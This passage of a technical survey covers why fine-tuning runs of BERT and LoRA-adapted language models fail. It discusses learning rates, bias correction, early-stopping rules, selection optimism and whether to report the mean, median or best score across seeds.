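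Vanishing gradients only partly explain why some runs fail, since something must first cause the gradients to vanish. The stronger evidence that optimisation is at fault is that the failures disappear with changes to the training procedure.

### Forgetting, small data and short training

One earlier explanation for failed runs was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new task. Mosbach and colleagues tested it by measuring how well three failed and three successful BERT models could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at this, while the successful ones had declined much less. Replacing about the top 10 of the failed models' 24 layers with their pretrained versions was often enough to restore the ability.

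Forgetting therefore accompanies failure but probably doesn't cause it. The failed models had not learned a new task that could have displaced the old one. The damage occurred because their top layers, which still had large gradients, kept changing while the lower layers did not.

Training for too few steps seems to cause much of the instability commonly attributed to small datasets themselves. The same researchers cut the CoLA, MRPC and QNLI training sets to 1,000 random examples and trained BERT with 25 seeds on each. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as a run on the full dataset takes, which for QNLI meant about 19,600 steps, or more than 300 passes over the data. The spread in scores returned almost to its original level, with no failed runs on MRPC or QNLI and one on CoLA. The average scores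 were still lower than with the full data.

A small dataset makes the model worse on average, but much of the instability comes from the small number of training steps it provides when the schedule is set in epochs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* likewise found a weak correlation between training size and spread. The experiment can't show whether the extra steps help by giving the model more time to recover or by lengthening the warm-up. Warm-up took 10% of the steps in both cases, so it grew with the longer training, and for CoLA the largest uncorrected update fell from 6.3 to 2.6 times the nominal peak.

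### Longer training with the correction

Mosbach and colleagues then proposed a recipe that keeps the peak rate of 0.00002, restores the correction and trains for 20 epochs instead of three. On RTE that is 3,120 steps. They compared it over 25 seeds with the default recipe and with Mixout, a method from 2020 that randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during training. The table gives the mean validation score and the standard deviation:

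| Task | Default recipe | Mixout | 20 epochs with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA (MCC) | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 51.9 ± 20.9 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

On CoLA, the spread fell from 25.6 points to 1.8. On RTE, the default recipe's spread was only 4.5 points, but most runs must have failed, because their mean of 50.9% is below the 53% from always guessing the most common label. A small spread is a good sign only if the mean is well above that baseline. Mixout still produced the best single RTE run, at 74.4%, compared with 71.1% for the longer recipe's best run.

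The recipe changes two things at once, so Mosbach and colleagues also varied them separately on RTE, training 450 models in all. With three epochs, removing the correction clearly hurt. Training longer with a smaller learning rate also gave stable results, and combining the correction with longer training worked best. They advise training until the training loss is almost zero, which did not lower validation accuracy in their tests.

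Zhang and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They used batches of 32, which halved the number of steps per epoch on RTE, and tested the models on a held-out half of the original validation set. Without the correction, 24 of 50 RTE runs had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the variation on all four small datasets they tested.

They then looked for other ways to improve on the corrected version. One was to train for longer. Another was to give the top layers new random weights before fine-tuning, on the theory that these layers are too specialised for the pretraining task. They reset between one and six of the 24 layers, choosing the number by validation score. The test results over 20 seeds, on tasks cut to 1,000 examples, were:

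| Task (1,000 examples) | Three epochs | Longer | Three epochs, top layers reset | Longer, top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| QQP | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

Three epochs on 1,000 examples is only 96 steps in this setup. The longer runs had between 200 and 3,200 steps, tuned for each task. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, longer training alone added 15 points and cut the spread to about a quarter of its previous size. Resetting the top layers added 14 points to the short runs but only 1.3 to the long ones, so longer training and resetting largely fix the same problem.

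Longer training does not always improve scores. On the full datasets, it raised RTE from 69.5% to 72.3%, but CoLA fell from 63.0 to 62.4 and MRPC from 90.8 to 90.5, both drops well within the spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single number of steps suits every task.

### Failed runs with adapters

Fine-tuning of large language models now usually includes Adam's bias correction, which Hugging Face's library has applied by default since July 2019. Runs with LoRA adapters still fail, mostly because the learning rate is too high.

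In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on four commercial datasets. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples with cosine decay, which took 78 to 625 steps depending on the batch size. Of 1,008 planned runs, 38 ended no better than the pretrained model, and all 38 were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate they tried, 0.003. Llama-3.1-8B failed at that rate on every dataset and with every batch size. Another 24 LoRA runs, also at 0.003, beat the pretrained model but finished with a loss well above their own best.

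The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, a third of the rate at which runs became unstable. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003. These rates apply to one way of scaling the adapter's output and were chosen by validation loss with fixed seeds, so the sweep shows which settings fail but not how often each one does.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, repeated each run three times, which shows how the spread changes near the limit. They trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with plain LoRA and several variants. DoRA trains the size and the direction of the weight change separately, and Init[AB] gives both LoRA matrices random starting values. With batches of 128, the accuracies in percent were:

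| Peak learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | Init[AB] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0011 | 20.3 ± 0.3 | 20.3 ± 0.6 | 20.7 ± 0.4 |
| 0.0020 | 17.0 ± 2.7 | 12.9 ± 10.0 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| 0.0036 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 4.4 ± 7.5 |
| 0.0063 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Every run succeeds at moderate learning rates and fails at the highest one, but at rates in between the outcome can depend on the seed. Two DoRA runs at about 18.7% and one at about 1.3% would give the mean of 12.9 and the standard deviation of 10.0. The best rate for all three methods is just below this unstable range, so a researcher who runs each setting once and picks the highest-scoring rate could easily pick one inside it.

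A simple model shows why the learning rate has an upper limit. Suppose the loss for one weight *w* is λ*w*²/2, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is λ*w*, so one step of plain gradient descent with rate η replaces *w* with (1 − ηλ)*w*. The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if η is below 2/λ. Above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. Adam is more complicated, but Lee and colleagues found the expected pattern when they measured the curvature at the start of training. PiSSA, a variant that starts LoRA from the dominant components of the pretrained weights, had about ten times the curvature of plain LoRA and needed a rate about ten times lower.

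Decaying the learning rate gives some protection against failed runs at high rates. O'Neill and colleagues reran part of their sweep on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate instead of cosine decay. They measured loss in nats, where guessing evenly between two options gives a loss of 0.69. At 0.0001, the constant schedule was better by 0.02 nats on average, probably because the rate was already too low and decay lowered it further. At the best rate, 0.001, cosine decay was better in all six comparisons, by 0.04 nats on average. At 0.003, the constant-rate runs ended between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above their own best checkpoint. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a similar result in pretraining, with five seeds per setting. Results barely varied between seeds except at the highest constant rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and the model did not fully recover.

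The evidence on warm-up is mixed. Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa for ten epochs at a peak rate of 0.0001, five times the usual rate for BERT. Without a schedule, the model scored 0 on CoLA and 50.5% on QNLI. Decay alone raised the CoLA score to 34.6 and left QNLI unchanged. With both warm-up and decay, the scores were 55.8 and 90.2%. The model also failed on QQP without a schedule, even though QQP was the largest and most stable of the 13 tasks Zhou and colleagues tested, so a large dataset does not protect a run from a rate that is too high.

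With adapters and well-chosen learning rates, warm-up seems to matter less. *Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested LoRA on a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model with 100,000 mathematics examples. Warm-up changed accuracy little but made it more consistent across batch sizes, while removing the decay lowered it by about five points. These tests appear to have used one seed per setting. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) compared 0, 25 and 100 warm-up steps for a 7-billion-weight model and found no benefit from warm-up. But 25 steps covered 96,000 examples there, so the result has little bearing on a run that sees 2,000 examples in total.

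### When the baseline is unstable

A new method looks better when some of the baseline's runs fail. If half of them end at chance, any method that prevents these failures will raise the average by many points, even if it doesn't improve runs that train properly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching on the bias correction and re-evaluating several methods for stabilising BERT. Mixout, which raised the RTE mean by 14 points over the default recipe in the table above, no longer gave a consistent benefit. On MRPC, for instance, it scored 90.4 against 90.8 for the standard method. Training with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values gave 69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% without it. The researchers suggest that these methods had mainly been compensating for the missing correction.

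Fine-tuning on MNLI before moving to the small task was the one method that kept its advantage, raising RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%. MNLI and RTE both involve judging whether one sentence implies another, so the model gained hundreds of thousands of relevant examples.

A recent paper by Chen and colleagues shows how a failed baseline can make a gain look larger. Their method adapts the warm-up to how sensitive the loss is to the learning rate, and the abstract highlights an improvement on QNLI from 49.46% to 91.78% when the method is added to the RAdam optimiser. The 49.46% baseline failed, since it is exactly the score from giving the same answer to every question (always giving the other answer scores 50.54%). Against ordinary Adam with warm-up, the method's gain on QNLI was 2.4 points, and Adam used the same peak rate of 0.0001 as every other method, which may not have suited it.

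The same problem affects comparisons between LoRA variants. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on such variants, and 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten were within 0.84 points of each other. They don't rule out real improvements, and mention one variant that its creators found about 2% better after a thorough search. Lee and Lee found that batch size can also determine which variant scores higher. PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches and lost with small ones, and each method's original paper had used the batch sizes that favoured it. At a fixed number of epochs, larger batches also mean fewer steps.

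The size of an improvement can therefore depend as much on the baseline's learning rate as on the new method. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), plain LoRA on a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model scored 66.2% at a rate of 0.00005, 77.6% at 0.0002 and 61.1% at 0.0005. The paper's own method was better at every rate, but its advantage ranged from 13.7 points at the lowest rate to 3.3 at LoRA's best rate, and the smaller figure is the fairer estimate.

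One failed run can have a similar effect. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth, 2026) compares versions of LoRA that train only one of the two adapter matrices, using eight seeds and a separately chosen learning rate for each version. In one comparison, the difference was 15.2 points, but one of the lower-scoring version's eight runs had diverged and scored 0%. It scored 75.6% when rerun. The zero lowered that version's average by about 9.5 points, which is more than half of the reported difference. At another learning rate that had tied with the chosen one on validation data, the difference was 3.6 points.

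## When should training stop, and how does that choice change the score?

"Early stopping" has two meanings in research on fine-tuning. Usually it means ending a single run when its validation score stops improving and keeping the checkpoint that scored best. Dodge and colleagues used the term for starting many runs with different seeds and discarding the weakest partway through, which is more clearly called run pruning. Both methods select by validation score, so both tend to inflate that score for the checkpoint or runs they keep.

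### The settings of a stopping rule

An early-stopping program works like this:

1. Train for a fixed number of steps, the evaluation interval, then measure the monitored quantity (such as loss or accuracy) on the validation set.
2. If the result beats the best value so far by more than a minimum improvement, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
3. End the run when the counter reaches the patience, or when the run reaches its maximum length.
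4. Load the best checkpoint.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, write the patience rule as a formula. With a patience of *T* epochs and a validation score *v*, the run ends at the first epoch *t* for which

$$v_{t-T} \ge \max(v_{t-T+1},\dots,v_t),$$

so a score that only equals the earlier best does not count as an improvement.

Each setting can change which model wins a comparison. Suppose two models have these validation accuracies, in percent:

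| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 78 | 77 |
| Model B | 72 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 75 |

With a patience of two, model A stops after epoch 4 with a best score of 74, and model B wins with 76. With a patience of three, model A reaches epoch 5 and wins with 78.

Patience counts evaluations, so its length in steps depends on the evaluation interval. A patience of three allows three epochs without improvement if the model is evaluated once per epoch, but only 0.3 epochs if it is evaluated ten times per epoch. With the second schedule, on RTE with batches of 16, training would stop at about step 62 if the model gave the same answer to every question at the first four evaluations. In the BERT runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the gradients of a successful run began to grow only after about 70 steps, so this rule could end a run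 that was about to start learning.

A minimum improvement threshold prevents tiny gains from resetting the patience counter. Deeplearning4j's *Early Stopping*, part of the manual for a Java machine-learning library, describes it as an optional addition to patience. If the threshold is too high, training can stop while the model is still improving steadily but slowly. With a threshold of two points and a patience of three, a model that gains half a point at every evaluation would stop after three evaluations. On a validation set of 100 examples, accuracy moves in steps of one point, so a threshold below one point has no effect.

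Unless you reload the checkpoint with the best validation score, which Hugging Face's Trainer doesn't do by default, the final model is the later one from the end of the waiting period.

### How long to wait

In the 1990s, Prechelt's *Early Stopping* measured how training longer affects both training time and validation error. One of its validation error curves had 16 local minima before the error rose for good at about epoch 400, unlike textbook curves, which fall smoothly to one minimum and then rise. The lowest minimum was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by 1.1%. Prechelt expected a similar gain on new data, but that is probably optimistic, because he chose epoch 205 for its low validation error.

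He compared three families of stopping rules. The first, GL, ends the run when the validation error *E* has risen by more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E(t)}{\min_{t'\le t}E(t')} - 1\right).$$

PQ divides this rise by a measure of recent progress on the training set, so a run continues while the training error is still falling quickly. UP ends the run when the validation error has increased at several successive checks, five epochs apart, however small the increases are. All three return the weights with the lowest validation error.

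Prechelt applied 14 versions of these rules to 1,296 runs on 12 datasets with 214 to 7,200 examples. The number after each name is its threshold, or for UP the number of successive increases. Training time and test error are relative to GL2:

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error reached by any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
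| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slow stopping rules took about four times as long as the fastest and lowered the test error by about 4% in relative terms, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 19.2%. Most of the training under the slow rules did not help. With PQ3, for example, training ran for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint that was returned.

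These were small networks trained from scratch, so the exact figures may not carry over to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is also often so short that saving time is a weak reason to stop early. A researcher can train for the full schedule, save checkpoints and choose one afterwards. Completing the schedule also lets a decaying learning rate reach its low values.

### Loss or accuracy

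Selecting by validation loss and selecting by validation accuracy can give different checkpoints. The usual classification loss for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.001 on one example that the model already gets wrong, accuracy does not change, but that example's loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9. On 100 validation examples, this raises the average loss by 0.046. A few confident mistakes can therefore make the loss rise while accuracy is steady or improving. However, accuracy often stays level for several evaluations on a small validation set, so training can reach its patience limit while the model is still improving.

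Apicella and colleagues compared choosing a checkpoint after a full run with letting the same quantity end the run. They trained small networks on 26 datasets of tabular data for up to 20,000 epochs, then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have ended each run. The table covers the networks trained with the usual loss. It shows how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the run, as a percentage of that best score. The figures are 95th percentiles, so only 5% of cases were worse:

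| Score that matters | Monitored quantity | Chosen after a full run | Patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| F1, averaged over classes | loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| F1, averaged over classes | F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| MCC | loss | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| MCC | MCC | 10.7% | 32.4% |

Monitoring the score that matters worked better than monitoring loss for choosing among finished checkpoints, but worse for deciding when to stop a run. The shortfalls from the best test score in a long run are somewhat exaggerated, because that best score is partly luck. The pattern did not hold for an image-classification network trained with the same loss, where monitoring accuracy gave smaller shortfalls than monitoring loss for both purposes. None of the experiments used language models.

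For language models, validation loss seems to be a reasonable guide to quality within one model and training recipe. O'Neill and colleagues used a language-model judge to score 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four commercial tasks. Lower loss was associated with higher judged quality, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 depending on the model and on whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Loss was a poor guide for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but lower judged quality.

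Tokenizers can cause part of such a mismatch. If two models split text into different units, their average losses per unit are not comparable. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, removed this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B had a lower loss than Qwen2.5-3B with every seed, by 0.042 bits per byte on average. But their generated answers overlapped about equally with the reference answers, scoring 30.5 and 30.6 on a 100-point scale.

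### Stopping in language-model fine-tuning

When researchers fine-tune large language models on thousands of examples, the validation loss is often lowest within about two epochs. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a project on Polish language models, reports a five-epoch run in which the loss was lowest after the first epoch and rose after every later one. The developers limited later fine-tuning to two or three epochs. Pant and colleagues trained for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and checked the validation loss every 100 steps. In the two Qwen runs for which they recorded the chosen checkpoint, it came from step 2,200, just before the end of the second epoch.

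O'Neill and colleagues also found that validation loss worsened after about two epochs. The models' judged quality on the task did not improve after that, and they became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but did not raise the best number of epochs beyond about two.

This seems to conflict with the BERT experiments, in which 20 epochs on RTE were better than three. But the length of an epoch depends on the dataset and batch size. Two epochs in the Nepali experiment are 2,250 steps, while three epochs on RTE are 468. The BERT studies also measured mainly accuracy, which can hold steady after the loss has started to rise. Current models can still be stopped too soon. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) replaced a fixed number of epochs with a procedure that adds epochs while the validation score is improving. Accuracy on tasks that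 Qwen-7B had not fully learned rose from 88.2% to 90.1%, and three other models gained between 1.0 and 1.9 points. Gains of this size can also come from a change of seed.

Validation sets for fine-tuning can be very small. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) trained for up to 200 epochs, with a patience of two epochs on 100 validation examples. For a model with 70% accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance alone could decide when such a run ends. Loss can be more dependable at this size. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models to write code and held out 10% of the problems, only 16 for one benchmark. The validation loss was 0.409 after the first epoch, 0.389 after the second, 0.444 after the third and 0.501 after the fifth. Holding out 49 problems gave the same choice of epoch. The choice was easy because there were only five candidates and the loss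 rose by more than 10% between the second epoch and the third.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, give a mathematical explanation of why a few epochs can be enough. They treat the fine-tuned model *f* as the pretrained model plus a correction that is linear in the weight changes Δθ:

$$f_{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx f_{\text{pretrained}} + \Delta\theta\,\nabla f_{\text{pretrained}}.$$

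For very wide networks whose weights move only slightly, an approximate theory puts an upper bound on the error after τ steps. With learning rate ε, one part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(ετ), while another grows as the weights move and the network's behaviour drifts from its starting point. The best stopping time balances the two. Its upper limit depends on how far the pretrained model is from the function it has to learn, so a model that starts close to its target needs few steps. Under this approximation, stopping early acts like a penalty on moving the weights away from their pretrained values, with fewer steps giving a stronger penalty.

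The theory assumes a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, while most fine-tuning uses Adam and a classification loss. The best stopping time can't be computed in practice, so Sun and Raskutti recommend using a held-out validation set to decide when to stop, as they did when fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-weight model. Their main experiments test other predictions of the theory, such as which tasks need more training examples, so they do not show that the predicted stopping time is right.

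Older theoretical work by Amari, Murata and colleagues suggests that early stopping matters less as datasets grow. They showed that with very many training examples, it helps only a little, even if training stops at the best moment.

### Selection optimism

Selection optimism is the amount by which a validation score is too high because that score was used to choose the checkpoint or run. Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores on RTE's 277 validation examples are independent. Each score has a standard error of 2.75 points. The highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 4.2 points above its true accuracy on average.

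Real checkpoints are not independent. They answer the same validation examples and share most of their mistakes, and selection can't exploit luck that all of them share. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). For yes-or-no tasks, the agreement *A* between equally accurate checkpoints gives the same result without an estimate of *r*. For ten checkpoints and *n* validation examples, the inflation is

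$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2n}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues found 92.8% agreement between separate runs on the GLUE version of RTE. With that agreement, the inflation for ten candidates falls from 4.2 points to 1.8. Checkpoints from a single run probably agree even more often. The inflation in points for other numbers of candidates is:

| Candidates | Independent scores | 92.8% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
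| 10 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

If one method gets 30 evaluations per run and another gets three, the first gains between 1.4 and 3.3 points in its best validation score from luck alone. Dodge and colleagues recommend evaluating often, because evaluating ten times per epoch gave higher best scores than evaluating once. They measured this only on the validation set, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better checkpoints and how much from luck.

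Selection does help when the candidates differ in true accuracy. If those accuracies vary as much as the sampling error does, on average half of the winner's lead over the rest is real and half is luck.

If a researcher uses the test set to decide when to stop training, the test score is inflated in the same way as a validation score, and no unused data remains for an unbiased estimate. An older version of the Deeplearning4j manual makes this mistake, describing the best model as the one with the highest accuracy on the test set.

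The same applies to a learning-rate cut that depends on a held-out score. Early stopping only picks one of the checkpoints, but a rate cut changes every later weight. If the program cuts the rate when the test score stalls, the test examples have influenced the model even if the researcher always reports the last checkpoint. Likewise, if a plateau schedule uses the validation score, the validation examples influence the model.

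Decisions about which runs to exclude can also depend on the test set. One of the Qwen runs by Pant and colleagues became unstable, and its validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps. They then defined a run as diverged if its validation loss after step 500 exceeded 1.5 times its best earlier value, and reported a different run with the same seed instead. The rule uses only validation loss, but they acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the unstable run's test scores.

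### Run pruning

Dodge and colleagues proposed a pruning rule with three settings. Start *t* runs, evaluate them all after a fraction *f* of training, and finish only the best *p*. Measured in full runs, the cost is

$$tf + p(1-f).$$

In their example for MRPC, they start 41 runs and continue only the best 11 after 30% of training. This takes as much compute as 20 full runs (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20), but lets the researcher choose from 41 starts.

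They found good settings by simulation, drawing 50,000 samples from their existing runs for each combination. On three of the four tasks, it was best to prune after 20% to 30% of training and to finish a number of runs equal to about half the budget. This works on the small tasks because a run's rank early in the first epoch predicts its final rank well. On SST, the ranking predicted the final one well only after two of the three epochs. Pruning gave small but fairly consistent gains over finishing every run. They chose the settings and measured the gains on the same runs, so they probably overestimated the gains a little.

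Much of the benefit of stopping runs early on small tasks probably comes from discarding failed runs, so there is less to gain when a better recipe prevents the failures. The average of the 11 surviving runs is not the average for the method, because it leaves out the discarded runs. A fair comparison has to give the other method the same budget and stopping rule.

Also, the more runs there are to choose from, the more the best validation score overstates the test score. Zhang and colleagues showed this with 50 BERT runs on each of four small tasks. They repeatedly drew a number of these runs at random, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its test score. As they drew more runs at a time, the expected validation score kept rising, but the expected test score eventually fell. They attribute this to overfitting the validation set, which for RTE was half of the original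 277 examples, and recommend 5 or 10 runs.

The fall may be partly an artefact of the simulation. When the number of draws is large, the procedure usually picks the same run, the one with the highest validation score of the 50. That run is in the sample 64% of the time with 50 draws, compared with 18% with ten. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends heavily on that run's test score. It seems safer to conclude that the benefit on new data levels off long before the validation score stops rising.

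### When there are too few examples to hold out

With 500 labelled examples, holding out 10% leaves 50 for validation. The standard error at 70% accuracy is then 6.5 points, too large to distinguish between most checkpoints. One alternative is to train for a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested longer training and chose the number of steps by the average validation score over eight seeds. Averaging over seeds stops one lucky run from determining the choice, although all eight runs share the same validation examples and so the same sampling error.

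Prechelt suggests using a validation set to find a reasonable stopping time, then adding those examples to the training set and retraining from scratch. This makes full use of scarce data but leaves no validation examples for checking the retrained model, though a training loss that stays at chance level would still reveal a failed run. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposes a stopping rule based on gradient statistics, which needs no held-out examples. Its experiments cover regression and neural networks, and predate BERT.

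Cross-validation uses every example for both training and scoring. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the data into ten parts and trains ten times, leaving out a different part for scoring each time. With 500 examples, the combined score has a sampling error of about 2 points, compared with 6.5 for a single part of 50. Each setting requires ten training runs. If the researcher picks the stopping time with the best cross-validation score and then reports that score, it is too high.

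Nested cross-validation uses two loops to keep the data used to choose the stopping time separate from the data used to score the model. The outer loop sets aside one part of the data as a test set. The inner loop runs cross-validation on the rest to choose the stopping time and any other settings. The researcher then retrains on all the data outside the test set with those settings, scores the model once on the test set, and repeats the process for each outer part. With five outer parts, five inner parts and four candidate settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 4 + 1) = 105 training runs, or 315 with three seeds for each.

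A version that needs less compute replaces the inner loop with one validation split. Apicella and colleagues used ten outer parts and held out 15% of each training portion for validation. With 1,000 examples, each run uses 765 for training, 135 for choosing the checkpoint and 100 for testing, and the ten runs together test on every example once. The stopping time can differ between runs, so the score describes the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, rather than any single model.

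## Should a paper report the mean, the median or the best run?

Even when every run follows the same stopping rule, each run gets its own score, and researchers usually report a single number for all of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning runs, which differed only in the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The mean is 73.8, the median is 76.2 and the best is 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 and a range of 7.7.

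The mean estimates the average score over many runs. It suits someone who trains many models and cares about their total score, such as a company that fine-tunes a separate model for each of 500 customers. The median estimates the score that half of all runs exceed. The best score doesn't estimate a fixed property of the method, because it tends to rise with the number of runs.

Someone who trains once is unlikely to get a score near the mean, since none of the three runs came within 2.4 points of it. For these three scores, the median is a closer guess at a single run, with an average error of 2.6 points compared with 3.4 for the mean. But the median leaves out the low run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the pattern looks more like an occasional failure than symmetric scatter, with about one run in three landing roughly 8 points low. If so, someone who trains once gets about 76 two times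 in three and about 69 the rest of the time. Three runs are weak evidence for that rate, though, and its 95% interval extends from 1% to 91%.

The choice of summary can also reverse a ranking, so a researcher who chooses it after seeing the scores can pick which method wins. Suppose a second method scored 75.0, 75.1 and 75.2. It would win on the mean, 75.1 to 73.8, but lose on the median, 75.1 to 76.2.

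### The case for the median

One bad run has little effect on the median. If the run that scored 68.7 had scored 20, the mean would have fallen to 57.5 but the median would still be 76.2. In the comparison of LoRA versions, one diverged run out of eight lowered its method's mean by about 9.5 points. Correcting that run would have moved the median by at most one place in the ranking of scores.

When scores fall into two clusters, the median describes a model that the method actually produces. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine models, from BERT to the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B, to detect made-up answers to questions. They used four training-set sizes and ran each of the 36 set-ups 59 times. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.50.

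RoBERTa-large with 2,000 training examples had a mean score of 0.884 over 59 runs, but almost no run scored close to that. Most scored about 0.97, and 12 scored below 0.70, several of them near chance. Reporting the standard deviation as well does not solve the problem. If the other 47 runs averaged 0.97, the 12 low ones must have averaged about 0.55, and the standard deviation would be about 0.17. The range 0.88 ± 0.17 then extends to 1.05, above the maximum possible score of 1.

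### The case against the median

The median is resistant to bad runs, so it also doesn't show how often they happen. In experiments by Choi and colleagues with 500 training examples, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large both had a median score of 0.97. RoBERTa-large scored below 0.70 in 13 runs, while BERT-base never did in 59 runs.

The median is also less precise than the mean when scores are normally distributed. With three runs, its variance is about 35% higher, so it is about as precise as a mean of 2.2 runs. The difference in variance grows to 43% with five runs and approaches 57% as the number of runs increases.

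With few runs, the median can also land on a failed run. Suppose each run fails independently with probability *q*. The median of three is a failed run when at least two of the three fail, which has probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

| Failure rate *q* | No failure in three runs | Median of three is a failed run | Median of five is a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
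| 20% | 51% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 33% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| 48% | 14% | 47% | 46% |

The last row is the failure rate of BERT on RTE without Adam's bias correction, where 24 of 50 runs were close to guessing. At that rate, the median of three runs comes from a failed run almost half the time, and taking the median of five barely lowers that chance.

The median of three runs is noisier than the mean in some cases where people use it. If all good runs get one score and all failed runs get another, and one run in three fails on average, the variance of the median is 2.6 times that of the mean. The median has the lower variance only when fewer than about 11% of runs fail.

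Choi and colleagues tested what happens when a reader takes a good summary as evidence that a method is safe to rerun. They set a minimum acceptable score of 0.70 and a tolerable failure rate of 10%, then applied several rules to the same runs:

| Rule for approving a set-up | Approved after 5 runs (of 36) | Approved after 59 runs (of 36) | Approved after 59 runs although more than 10% of runs missed 0.70 |
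|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| Median at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| Observed failure rate at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| 90% upper bound on the failure rate at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The same number of unreliable set-ups passed whether judged by the mean or the median, and more runs did not make either rule stricter. This is expected, because neither statistic measures how often a set-up fails. It matters because readers often see only the mean or the median.

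### What to print beside a median

A paper that reports a median should also give the number of runs, the number that fell below a stated minimum score, and every score, or the lowest and highest if there are too many to print. With three runs, printing all three scores takes no more room than printing a mean and standard deviation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the evaluation of programs that write software, recommends giving every run's score along with the mean and standard deviation.

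Researchers should fix the minimum score before training. One of the three Greek-reasoning runs falls short of a minimum of 70, but all three meet a minimum of 65. Researchers should also include discarded runs in the count, since otherwise it covers only the runs they chose to keep.

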